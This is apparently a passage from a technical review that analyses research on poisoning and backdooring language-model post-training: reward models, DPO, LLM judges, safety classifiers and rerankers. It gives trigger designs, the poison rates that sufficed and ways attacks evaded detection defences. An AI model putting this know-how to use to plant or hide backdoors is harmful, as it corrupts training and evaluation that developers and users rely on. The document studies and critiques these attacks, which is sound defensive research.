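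In a simplified case, the policy has two possible replies to a triggered prompt, one harmful and one safe, and gives the harmful one with probability p. If the harmful reply earns Δ more reward, the expected reward is p·Δ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds of the harmful reply is p(1 − p)·Δ. This is about 0.01·Δ at p = 1% and 0.25·Δ at p = 50%, so a policy that gives the harmful reply 1% of the time learns to favor it about 25 times more slowly than one that gives it half the time.

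The penalty for drifting from the original model adds to the difficulty because it makes the result depend on the starting policy. With Δ = 5 and τ = 1, a policy that initially gave the harmful reply 0.1% of the time ends up giving it about 13% of the time, while one that started at 30% ends at about 98%.

More poison helps the attacker by strengthening the reward model's preference for harmful replies and by giving the policy more triggered prompts on which it might happen to produce one. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two passes over data with 3% poison. The backdoor then appeared, but it was weaker than after one pass at 5%, even though the policy had trained on more triggered prompts in total. They infer that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. A likely reason is that every batch also contains clean prompts, which train the policy to refuse.

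Poisoning only one topic, murder, took less poison: 3% was enough to make the policy produce harmful replies on that topic, though the backdoor spread little to others. Single-topic poison had reversed the reward model's preferences across the whole test set, so a reward model can have a universal backdoor while the policy learns only part of it.

The policy's average harmlessness on prompts without SUDO stayed the same as the poison rate rose. But in the sample replies to such prompts, both policies with 10% poison repeatedly answered with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but which a user would very likely notice. The poison may not have caused this, because the unpoisoned policies also gave odd answers such as "Sorry, what?", and Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process easily degenerated.

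They concluded that this kind of training is surprisingly robust and that 5% is probably more than an attacker could poison in practice. The experiment may understate the threat because they could not write prompts aimed at the model under attack, as a real annotator could. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the prompts from reward-model training, which may overstate it.

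### What happens when the fine-tuning data contains the same trigger

Because the fine-tuning data also contained poisoned conversations, it is unclear how much the reward model contributed on its own. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the poison at each stage separately. They studied three training pipelines, in which supervised fine-tuning was followed by PPO, by DPO, or by DPO and then PPO. Their models were Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

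They fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned a share of these refusals by adding "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request and replacing the refusal with a compliant answer. The poisoning rate is a percentage of the refusals only, so 2% means 90 examples, or about 0.4% of all the fine-tuning data. That was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger before preference training began, while the models still refused nearly all other harmful requests. For the reward model, they used the same Anthropic harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and swapped the labels on prompts containing the trigger.

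PPO with a clean reward model almost entirely removed the backdoor created by the 2% fine-tuning poison. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered requests the policy complied with, fell to near zero in all four models. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data without fine-tuning poison also gave a success rate near zero. With both poisons, the backdoor survived PPO in the three larger models, but it did not survive in Qwen3 1.7B even with 10% reward-model poison.

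The calculation with two replies explains this pattern. Fine-tuning poison alone makes the policy likely to comply at first, but a clean reward model penalises the harmful replies until the policy stops producing them. A poisoned reward model alone would reward those replies, but a policy that almost always refuses rarely produces them. With both kinds of poison, the policy already complies with triggered requests when PPO begins, and the reward model rewards it for doing so.

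The chart that shows the reward-model attack failing alone and succeeding in combination is probably mislabelled, because its caption names Qwen3 1.7B, the one model that resisted the combined attack. Separate results for Llama-3 8B support the pattern in the chart, since triggered and ordinary replies differed only when both stages contained poison.

This casts some doubt on the 5% threshold from 2023. Rando and Tramèr's fine-tuning data contained poison, which may have given their policies the head start that the reward model needed. They found that fine-tuning on this data alone, at rates of 5% and 10%, did not create a universal backdoor, but it could still have made harmful replies more likely. Their footnote about clean fine-tuning data is evidence against this explanation. The two studies also differ in models, triggers and PPO settings, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Rerunning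 the 2023 experiment with clean fine-tuning data and publishing the figures would settle it.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it. Their PPO experiments don't show this, because in the successful runs the reward model was already poisoned when PPO began. Those runs show that a poisoned reward can preserve a backdoor, but not that it can revive one. The three-stage pipeline is a better test, because clean DPO followed the poisoned fine-tuning. In that pipeline, PPO with a 5% poisoned reward model did not bring the backdoor back, though a backdoor planted during DPO did persist through PPO with the poisoned reward model.

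The combined attack also seems to need coordination. Another experiment on Llama used one trigger for 1% of the refusals and a different one for 3% of the reward model's data. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the reward-model trigger had almost none. The lower poison rates could explain part of this, but two attackers who don't share a trigger would not necessarily help each other.

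To measure the success rates, people read replies to 250 held-out requests and counted each reply that agreed to help, even if it contained nothing dangerous. Sanderson and colleagues therefore also scored the replies with a clean reward model, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail. With more poison in the fine-tuning data, triggered replies became more harmful even where the success rate stayed about the same.

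DPO was much easier to poison in their experiments. Poisoning 2% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate without any poisoned fine-tuning data, while poisoning 5% had almost no effect through a reward model and PPO. DPO was less vulnerable in the results reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), where 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make models express a negative opinion of AI whenever it was the subject. The models came to prefer the attacker's reply on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but they produced the attacker's behaviour on only 30% of held-out prompts in one case and 7% in the other. With or without a separate reward model, it is easier to train a model to rank a given reply higher than to train it to write a similar one.

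Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because they consider it robust to poisoned preferences by construction. Their reasoning applies when a fixed rule checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem, because there are no preference labels to corrupt. But developers can also use GRPO with a reward model learned from preference labels, which can be poisoned. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that even with rule-based rewards, a small amount of poisoned data can plant a jailbreak backdoor during training.

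### Triggers that work in words the model has not met

A fixed word like SUDO works only for people who know it, and an inspector may notice the same strange string in hundreds of prompts. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a whole category of language as the trigger. The attacker wants the model to comply with violent requests whenever the user sounds angry, even in words new to the model.

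They had GPT-4.1 write 4,700 angry phrases for training and 560 for testing that varied in subject, tone and style. To choose triggers for the poisoned data, they converted each training phrase into a vector with a language model and kept the ten directions in which the phrases varied most. They then clustered the phrases by similarity and took the one nearest the centre of each cluster. The attacker appends these phrases to violent prompts and swaps the labels. At a 1% poisoning rate they used 100 phrases about four times each, and at 10% they used 2,000 phrases about twice each.

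Using more phrases covers more ways of expressing anger, but with a fixed amount of poison, each phrase appears less often. Beyond a certain number of phrases, the model no longer learns the connection well.

Most of their experiments used DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B and a 10% poisoning rate, 85.6% of violent requests containing an unfamiliar angry phrase received a harmful reply. The figure was 63.4% when they picked the same number of angry phrases for training at random, and 51.2% when they used SUDO in training. Phrases about fear gave a similar advantage over random selection.

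They also trained two smaller models with PPO and a poisoned scalar reward model. The harmful reply rates, in per cent, were:

| Model and poison rate | SUDO, same trigger | GREAT, familiar phrases | SUDO, unfamiliar phrases | GREAT, unfamiliar phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 62.5 | 60.0 | 42.0 | 57.3 |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 70.1 | 68.5 | 46.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 62.3 | 63.2 | 43.7 | 65.5 |
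| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 70.3 | 74.5 | 49.4 | 75.4 |

With GREAT, unfamiliar phrases worked almost as well as familiar ones, so the models had learned something more general than a list of strings. The same attack was somewhat more effective with DPO, by 3 to 7 points on unfamiliar phrases.

The absolute rates make the attack look stronger than it was. The SUDO poisoning did not link anger to harmful replies, yet models poisoned this way still gave harmful replies to 42% to 49% of the violent requests with angry phrases. They would probably have given many of these replies without a backdoor. The advantage of GREAT over SUDO, 15 to 26 percentage points, is a better estimate of what the angry triggers added.

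Dutta and colleagues also measured harmful replies to inputs that should not activate the backdoor, and found rates of about 22% to 25% after PPO. Only a quarter of those inputs were violent requests without a trigger. The rest were ordinary requests for help, some with a trigger. The combined rate doesn't show how often the models comply with violent requests without a trigger, which matters most for a hidden backdoor.

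The results at 1% poison don't show that the threshold for PPO has fallen from 5%, because Dutta and colleagues both concentrated the poison on violent prompts and tested on violent prompts. This resembles the narrower attack that needed less poison in 2023. Their method also puts poisoned examples into the supervised fine-tuning data. Their attack did succeed on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the resistance of Qwen3 1.7B.

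Angry phrases stand out less in prompts than SUDO does. When Dutta and colleagues added their phrases to prompts, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose by 2.7%, compared with 59% for SUDO. They also tested six existing defences on a Llama-3.2-1B model trained with DPO on 10% poisoned data. Without a defence, unfamiliar phrases produced harmful replies 75.8% of the time. Five defences left that rate above 70%. The sixth, averaging the model's weights with those of a clean model, lowered it to 53.2%, but it requires already having a clean model.

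They then asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples in the training data. It did better the more they told it about the attack, and in the most detailed instructions they told it to look for outbursts unrelated to the request. The outbursts are unrelated because the method attaches phrases to prompts at random, and an attacker could remove this clue by writing each outburst to suit its prompt.

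## Poisoned fine-tuning data in generative judges: the BadJudge experiments

Fine-tuning data for a generative judge has more parts to corrupt than preference pairs do, because each example also contains a rubric and a written critique. Tong and colleagues presented their experiments on such data at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their attacker owns a chatbot and wants a judge to overrate it, for instance on a public leaderboard. This takes two backdoors, one that makes the chatbot put a trigger in every answer and one that makes the judge reward that trigger.

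### The chatbot and the judge

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the chatbot, a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 conversations that all contained the trigger. They gave it the 80 prompts of MT-Bench and checked by hand that the trigger appeared in its answers. Most of their results come from these 80 answers alone, so each answer accounts for 1.25 percentage points.

BadJudge trained each Mistral judge for one pass over 100,000 examples. For pairwise judges, it used Preference-Collection, a companion dataset to Feedback-Collection. In most experiments, 10% of the examples were poisoned. When the trigger was "cf", it appeared at the start of the response.

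BadJudge leaves the critique unchanged except for the score in its last sentence. In one example, the critique approves of advice to a school principal but finds that it "lacks the depth of a score 5 response". It still ends with "So the overall score is 5", followed by the final score. The false score therefore appears twice, and a judge that has learned to write it in the closing sentence only has to repeat it as the final score.

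The chatbot's answers are poor, averaging between 1.6 and 2.0 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and usually about 1.5 from the unpoisoned judge. The attack has to turn very low scores into top scores, which is a demanding test of the backdoor. Clean accuracy is measured mostly on bad answers, so the test could miss a poisoned judge that misgrades good ones. Even on these answers, the unpoisoned judge gives exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time.

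### What each level of access achieved

Besides "cf", Tong and colleagues tried a style trigger, which rewrites the response in Biblical language, and a syntax trigger, which forces its sentences into a fixed pattern that opens with a subordinate clause. The attacker could control only the inputs, the inputs and labels, or also the choice of examples. At 10% poison, the pointwise judge gave these results (top scores and clean accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy at 42.5 before poisoning):

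| Access | Trigger | Top scores, before → after | Mean score, before → after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | "cf" | 0 → 1.25 | 1.31 → 2.33 | 55.0 |
| Inputs only | Style | 0 → 0 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 47.5 |
| Inputs only | Syntax | 0 → 0 | 1.39 → 1.34 | 51.2 |
| Inputs and labels | "cf" | 0 → 25.0 | 1.35 → 2.96 | 46.2 |
| Inputs and labels | Style | 13.8 → 85.0 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 23.8 |
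| Inputs and labels | Syntax | 0 → 10.0 | 1.38 → 1.70 | 43.8 |
| Full | "cf" | 0 → 93.8 | 1.51 → 4.90 | 45.0 |
| Full | Style | 5.0 → 62.5 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 33.8 |
| Full | Syntax | 5.0 → 87.5 | 1.77 → 4.71 | 25.0 |

With full access and "cf", 75 of the 80 poor answers received a 5, and clean accuracy did not fall.

An attacker who controlled only the inputs gained very little. One of 80 answers reached the top score, although the mean rose by a point with the trigger "cf". This is probably the 20% "score inflation" in the paper's abstract, since one point is a fifth of five. A weak effect is plausible because the trigger appears only in responses that deserve a 5 anyway, so the judge can learn to predict the score from the content without relying much on the trigger. There were also fewer such responses, about 2,000 if the random subset was 10% of the data.

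Even the one-point rise is weak evidence, because the mean score before poisoning already varies by about 0.8 points across the three rows for the style trigger, from 1.55 to 2.38. The attacker's level of access can't explain this variation, since the judge hasn't been poisoned yet, and no other cause is known.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with access. That holds for "cf" and the syntax trigger, but the style trigger worked better when the attacker could not choose the examples. The large gap for "cf" is also hard to explain. With full access, all 10,000 poisoned examples have a false score of 5, compared with some 8,000 when the attacker controls only inputs and labels. In both datasets "cf" always goes with a 5, so the judge should learn nearly the same rule from either. Yet it gave a 5 to 93.8% of the answers with full access and 25% with control of only inputs and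 labels. In a separate test with full access, 1,000 false scores were enough to make the judge give a 5 to at least 76% of the answers.

The cause may be variation between training runs, or a difference between the code and its description. The paper reports averages over three random seeds, but every percentage in the main table is, allowing for rounding, a multiple of 1.25. That pattern would result from a single run on 80 answers, but usually not from an average of three runs. The list of training settings also includes only one seed. The 25% figure for the most realistic of these attackers, a dishonest annotator, is therefore a poor guide to what the attack could achieve.

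The same method can also lower a competitor's scores. The attacker releases a model that always writes the trigger, a competitor unknowingly builds on it, and the poisoned judge gives the trigger the lowest score. The unpoisoned judge already gave these weak answers a 1 between 61% and 81% of the time, so the attack could not add much. When the attacker controlled the labels, the rate rose to between 95% and 100%. For the trigger "cf", it was 96.2% whether or not the attacker chose the examples, which adds to the doubt about the gap in the first experiment.

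Tong and colleagues report an average change in clean accuracy of −2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.8, but the eighteen changes in their main table average −5.5 points. Nearly all of the loss comes from attacks on a rival, which lowered accuracy by 9.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for attacks that favour the attacker's own chatbot.

### How few poisoned examples were enough

To find out how much poison the judge needs, Tong and colleagues varied the rate with full access and the "cf" trigger. Their appendix gives these results:

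| Poison rate | Poisoned examples | Top scores, before → after | Mean score, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.5 → 76.3 | 2.03 → 4.54 | 45.0 → 22.5 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0 → 67.5 | 1.79 → 4.25 | 45.0 → 23.75 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0 → 95.0 | 1.99 → 4.93 | 45.0 → 35.0 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3.75 → 95.0 | 1.95 → 4.43 | 45.0 → 45.0 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0 → 97.5 | 2.04 → 4.95 | 45.0 → 27.5 |

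Poisoning 1% of the judge's fine-tuning data, or a thousand examples, was enough to turn most of the chatbot's poor scores into top scores. Poisoning more than 5% hardly increased the success rate. BadJudge did not test rates below 1%, so the smallest number of poisoned examples that would work is unknown.

The main text and the appendix give different figures for the 1% setting. In the main text, the judge gives the top score 81.2% of the time, and clean accuracy suffers only a "marginal drop" of about 5 points. In the appendix, clean accuracy falls by half, from 45% to 22.5%. The two sets of figures roughly agree that the attack works, but they differ in how noticeable it would be. A developer might well overlook a loss of 5 points, but would probably investigate if agreement with the reference model fell by half.

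The 10% row also contains an error. The appendix gives a mean of 4.43, but if 95% of the scores are 5, the mean must be at least 4.75, even if all the other answers count as zero.

Clean accuracy improves as the poison rate rises from 1% to 10%, then drops again at 20%. On their conference poster, Tong and colleagues say simply that it increases with the poison rate. Oddly, 1,000 poisoned examples harm clean accuracy more than 10,000 do. Perhaps a judge trained on only a few poisoned examples learns to give higher scores in general, and needs more of them to learn to do so only when "cf" is present. If so, the judge with 1% poison would also overrate answers without the trigger. The paper doesn't report mean scores for such answers, so its results can't confirm or rule this out.

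The formula for BadJudge's training objective averages the loss over the ordinary examples and the poisoned ones separately, then adds the two averages. Taken literally, this would give 1,000 poisoned examples as much influence as 99,000 ordinary ones, and the poison rate would hardly matter. However, the paper's pseudocode mixes all the examples into one dataset, as fine-tuning normally does, so the formula is probably just loose notation. The code is public, so readers can check which version it implements.

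### Pairwise judges

For pairwise judges, Tong and colleagues compared the chatbot's answers with those of Gemma 9B, a stronger model from Google. The attack succeeds when the judge prefers the chatbot. With full access and "cf", 1% poison was enough for the chatbot to win 98.8% of the comparisons, or 79 out of 80. At 10% poison the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Access | Wins with "cf", before → after | Clean accuracy with "cf", before → after | Wins with style trigger, before → after | Wins with syntax trigger, before → after |
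|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 18.8 → 31.2 | 78.75 → 65.0 | 26.2 → 7.5 | 21.2 → 7.5 |
| Inputs and labels | 27.5 → 25.0 | 78.75 → 43.8 | 23.8 → 7.5 | 18.8 → 6.25 |
| Full | 22.5 → 95.0 | 78.75 → 53.8 | 21.2 → 10.0 | 21.2 → 6.25 |

An attacker who controlled both the inputs and the labels gained nothing, which is even stranger than the similar result for pointwise judges. If the original verdicts were evenly split, about 5,000 of the 10,000 poisoned examples had false labels, five times as many as in the successful attack at a 1% poisoning rate.

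The judge poisoned with full access also lost 25 points of clean accuracy. It agreed with the reference model 53.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so anyone who tested it before use would have rejected it. The paper calls the drop slight.

Tong and colleagues added five worked examples of careful grading to the judge's instructions as a possible defence. Clean accuracy rose to 85%, above its level before the poisoning, but the chatbot still won 93.8% of its comparisons. The judge had evidently kept most of its ability to compare answers. A developer who used such a prompt would therefore see an accurate judge, even though the backdoor still worked.

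The judge may also have learned to answer A whenever "cf" appeared anywhere, which is easier than learning to prefer the response that contains it. In the examples in the paper's appendix, the trigger is always in response A and the false verdict is always A. If all the poisoned data followed this pattern, the judge didn't need to work out which response contained the trigger. The simpler rule would only help a chatbot whose answers came first. The paper doesn't mention shuffling the order, so the 98.8% may not carry over to a judge that sees the answers in random order.

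The style and syntax triggers made the chatbot lose more often, even when the attacker had full access, probably because the rewriting ruined the answers. In one poisoned response, the style trigger turned advice about two quarrelling teachers into a call to "put on the whole armour of God for the battle". The syntax trigger produced broken English with references to "mr. america 's taxes". A pairwise judge compares such text with a competent answer from Gemma, so the backdoor would have to outweigh the difference in quality. Judging by these examples, a person reading the training data would notice either trigger, although the paper describes these two as the inconspicuous ones.

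Tong and colleagues illustrate the danger with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They estimate that an attacker would need to poison 2,400 of its 240,000 questions and 900 of its 90,000 votes. They calculated these figures as 1% of each total and did not test the attack on Arena data. Their 1% result also assumes full access, which someone who only votes on the website does not have.

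### Other base models and other parts of the input

With the same 10% "cf" poisoning and full access, pointwise judges built on Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were also vulnerable. The share of answers given the top score rose from 0% to 90% for Qwen and from 1.25% to 78.75% for Llama, compared with 93.8% for Mistral. BadJudge calls Llama the most robust of the three, though it differs from Mistral by only 12 answers. Clean accuracy was low but unchanged, at 27.5% for Qwen and 36.25% for Llama.

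The attacker can also put "cf" in the instruction or the rubric. A trigger in the instruction produced top scores 60% of the time, and one in the rubric 67.5%, compared with 93.8% for one in the response. One passage in the paper describes instructions as "just as vulnerable" as responses, but the poster correctly ranks the response as the most vulnerable and the instruction as the least.

A pointwise judge can learn a trigger in the question, as the training formulas suggest. But a trigger in the question or rubric would give the same boost to every chatbot graded with it, so only a trigger in the response helps the owner of one particular chatbot.

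### Rerankers, safety classifiers and a paper reviewer

Tong and colleagues also poisoned two evaluators that do a different job. One is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance before a chatbot uses them. They built it from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and inserted "cf" into 20,000 of 200,000 training passages. On 6,980 test queries, the poisoned reranker ranked the attacker's passage first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the clean one. A standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.226 to 0.205.

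BadJudge treats the BERT reranker as a type of judge, but it returns only a relevance score, with no critique or verdict, which makes it more like a scalar reward model. The attack therefore suggests that scalar reward models are easy to poison too. It can't show whether they are easier to poison than generative judges, because the reranker is far smaller than the judges and learned a different task from different data.

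The other evaluator is a safety classifier with about a billion parameters. After 10% poisoning, it labelled 82.87% of triggered unsafe prompts as safe, and its clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. (The abstract gives 89% and one passage gives 83.9%, but the results table and the poster both give 82.87%.) The rate was already 45% before the attack, so the backdoor added about 38 points. That baseline is surprisingly high for a classifier with 92.7% accuracy. If both figures come from the same test set, at most about a sixth of its prompts can be unsafe.

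*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection that also includes safety classifiers. It contains about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, released for testing defences. In one group, the model has to classify a message in one word, and the attacker trains it to answer "safe" to harmful messages that contain "pls". The training data pairs each poisoned message with the same message without "pls", correctly labelled as unsafe. These pairs teach the model that only the trigger changes the answer. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report high attack success rates and negligible losses on clean tasks across the whole collection. Tong and colleagues do not describe adding such pairs, and leaving them out might explain some of the clean accuracy that their judges lost.

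A judge of scientific papers was much harder to poison. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), researchers used a language-model agent to write triggers that fit naturally into the text. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,247 papers and reviews from earlier ICLR conferences, and tried to make it recommend a "strong accept" whenever a certain kind of phrase appeared in the abstract. When they taught the model to review papers before adding the poison, the attack succeeded 56% of the time at a 50% poison rate. Without that first stage, the success rate stayed below 23%.

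The researchers suspect that the length of the papers weakens the trigger. This is plausible, since a scientific paper is far longer than a chatbot's answer, but they did not test shorter papers. Dataset size may also matter. If the 50% refers to the 2,247 reviews, that is about 1,100 poisoned examples, close to the 1,000 that made up 1% in the Mistral experiments. Similar numbers of poisoned examples would then have produced modestly different success rates, 56% against 76%, despite the very different poisoning rates.

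### Finding and removing the backdoor

Tong and colleagues tested three ways of detecting triggered answers at the time of grading, using the judges poisoned with full access. The first, ONION, removes one word at a time and flags a text if the rest becomes much more probable under GPT-2, a small language model. The second, BKI, looks for words that cause abrupt changes in the model's hidden state. For the third, they gave Llama-3.1-70B the judge's critique and score and asked whether the two contradicted each other. The table lists the share of answers that each method flagged, in per cent:

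| Method | With "cf" | With style trigger | With syntax trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 93.75 | 81.25 | 78.75 | 81.25–82.5 |
| BKI | 0 | 0 | 52.5 | 20.0 |
| Critique against score | 26.25 | 66.25 | 42.5 | 77.5 |

ONION flagged nearly everything, whether or not it contained a trigger. BKI missed the trigger "cf" completely. The comparison of critique and score flagged clean answers more often than triggered ones. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor is well hidden.

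The third result probably comes from a mistake in the prompt. The instructions tell the model to answer "yes" if the critique contradicts the score, but all five worked examples do the opposite. They answer "yes" when a critique full of praise comes with a score of 5, and "no" when a critique that lists serious faults comes with the same score. If Llama followed the examples, every figure in the last row should be subtracted from 100%. The method would then have caught 73.75% of the answers with "cf", 33.75% with the style trigger and 57.5% with the syntax trigger, with false alarms on 22.5% of clean answers.

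Llama may not have followed the examples every time, and someone would have to repeat the test with a corrected prompt to find out. But the reversed figures are what one would expect from a judge trained on fault-finding critiques that end in a 5. If those figures are right, the written critique offers some protection that a single number can't, at least against an attacker who doesn't rewrite the critique.

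None of these tests examined the training data. A count of first words would probably reveal that a thousand responses begin with "cf". More natural triggers would be harder to find. In a test on product recommendations, *AutoBackdoor* used GPT-4 to pick out poisoned prompts. GPT-4 caught nearly all of those with rare words inserted, but only 5% to 8% of those in which the paper's agent had written the trigger.

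A defender who has only the finished model can search for the trigger directly. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, one at a time into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three more sophisticated methods, which use gradients to construct a suspicious input, never found the trigger and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

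The search was easier because the real trigger was always on the list and the testers knew where in the prompt to insert it. Still, it casts doubt on the argument by Tong and colleagues, who rule out such methods because a judge can write endlessly many different texts. A defender only needs to check whether some token makes bad answers score 5. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million verdicts, which is manageable when each verdict is one word but takes far more computation when each one follows a 200-word critique. The search would also miss a trigger based on style, because no single token activates it.

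Tong and colleagues had more success removing the backdoor than detecting it. Further fine-tuning cut the rate of top scores from 93.8% to 6.25%, but the mean score stayed at 2.79, well above the pre-attack mean of 1.51. Averaging the weights of the poisoned pointwise judge with those of a poisoned pairwise judge cut the rate to 0% for pointwise grading, but the attacker's chatbot still won 58.8% of pairwise comparisons.

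## Corrupted labels without a trigger, and what accuracy tests fail to show

A backdoored model can pass an ordinary accuracy test because the test contains no trigger. Corruption without a trigger can affect the model's behaviour on any input, including those in an ordinary test. Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it ranks held-out pairs the way the annotators did. In several experiments, that count barely changed even when many of the training labels were wrong.

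### Swapping labels at random

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs, which cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu then trained scalar reward models on this data, starting from DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average margin shrank much faster. To summarise its decline, Wu used ED50, a term from pharmacology for the dose that produces half of the full effect. Here it means the swap rate at which the average margin is half of what it was with clean labels. Wu estimated it by fitting the curve

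m(s) = m₀ / (1 + e^(k(s − s₅₀))),

where s is the swap rate, m₀ is the margin without swaps, k sets the steepness and s₅₀ is the ED50. The result was 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

The Bradley–Terry loss explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose 90% of honest annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, so p = 0.9. If a share s of the labels then swaps at random, the share that favours A becomes

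p′ = (1 − s)·p + s·(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability σ(margin) equals p′, so the ideal margin is log(p′ / (1 − p′)). The table shows this calculation for the imaginary pair, next to the accuracy DeBERTa actually lost.

| Swap rate | Labels favouring A (calculated) | Ideal margin (calculated) | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy, in points (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
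| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

Raising the swap rate shrinks the margin, but the margin stays above zero until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above zero, so a perfectly fitted model with unlimited data would lose no accuracy at a swap rate of 30%. With limited data it loses some, because chance can more easily reverse a small margin. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the scaling trend still held when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, though the paper suggests that the noise takes more comparisons to average out.

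By the same formula, the margin of the imaginary pair halves at a swap rate of about 19%, and every pair's margin has at least halved by 25%. DeBERTa's ED50 is consistent with this, but Gemma's is above 25%, so the formula doesn't fully describe what happened in training. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but a comparison of two models that also differ in design is weak evidence for that.

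Accuracy also fails to reflect changes that cancel out. At a swap rate of 10%, the corrupted DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean one. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these rankings would probably also change between two clean training runs.

A developer who had a clean model for comparison could detect the corruption. A standard statistical test comparing the two models detected it 64% of the time at a 10% swap rate and every time at 20%. But a developer with only the corrupted data has no clean model, and an accuracy in the low sixties would not look suspicious on this dataset, because Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time.

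### Whether a smaller margin does any harm

Developers can make up for smaller rewards by weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model, so halving the margin does not necessarily halve the benefit from training. Changes in ranking are more serious because no rescaling can undo them.

Wu tested for this with best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores N answers to the same prompt and keeps the highest, so only the ranking matters. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models chose among them, and a clean reward model scored the choices. Choosing with a clean model raised the score by 0.335 over a random answer. This gain shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50%.

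Wu emphasises that the corrupted models' scores for the chosen answers kept rising as N grew, and calls this an illusion of optimisation. The same would happen with any reward model, even one that gave random scores, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 16. An accuracy test would detect the complete failure at 50%, where accuracy was at chance, but could miss the partial loss at 10% to 30%.

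Part of that loss comes from a growing preference for long answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at a swap rate of 30%. The reward model apparently relies more on superficial features when the labels contain less information.

### Random noise in graded labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied noise in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators grade each comparison on seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They trained a scalar reward model from Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike plain Bradley–Terry, their loss function also learns thresholds that divide the range of possible margins into seven intervals, one for each level.

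They replaced a share of the labels with randomly drawn levels and tested the models on RM-Bench and on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. A random level reverses the direction of a preference only three times in seven, since it can also agree with the original or be a tie. The second column of the table accounts for this, assuming no original label was a tie.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (calculated) | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
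|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline. It does on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the model lost 3.9 points overall and 8.2 in reasoning. Some of this loss may be chance, since RewardBench accuracy also varied between 80.8% and 84.6%, with no clear trend, in a second test that moved labels up or down by one level. They conclude from the second test that their method is robust to annotators who misjudge the scale. However, a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into its opposite, so the test provides little evidence about swapped labels.

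This model lost 3.9 points on RewardBench when about a tenth of preferences were reversed, while DeBERTa lost 0.9 on Anthropic's data. With about a fifth reversed, the losses were 8.6 and 2.5 points. One likely reason is that HelpSteer2 has fewer than 9,000 training pairs, so the errors average out less. Another is that errors in Anthropic's test labels shrink the measured gap between good and bad models. Ordinary validation is therefore more likely to reveal random corruption when the dataset is small and the test labels are reliable.

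Even on a reliable test, accuracy does not distinguish narrow mistakes from confident ones. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues' model made 282 errors with an average wrong margin of 0.50, while a model trained with plain Bradley–Terry made 433 with an average of 3.83. They regard the smaller margin as an 87% reduction in severity. Some of that reduction may only reflect a difference in scale, because their method deliberately keeps rewards within a small range.

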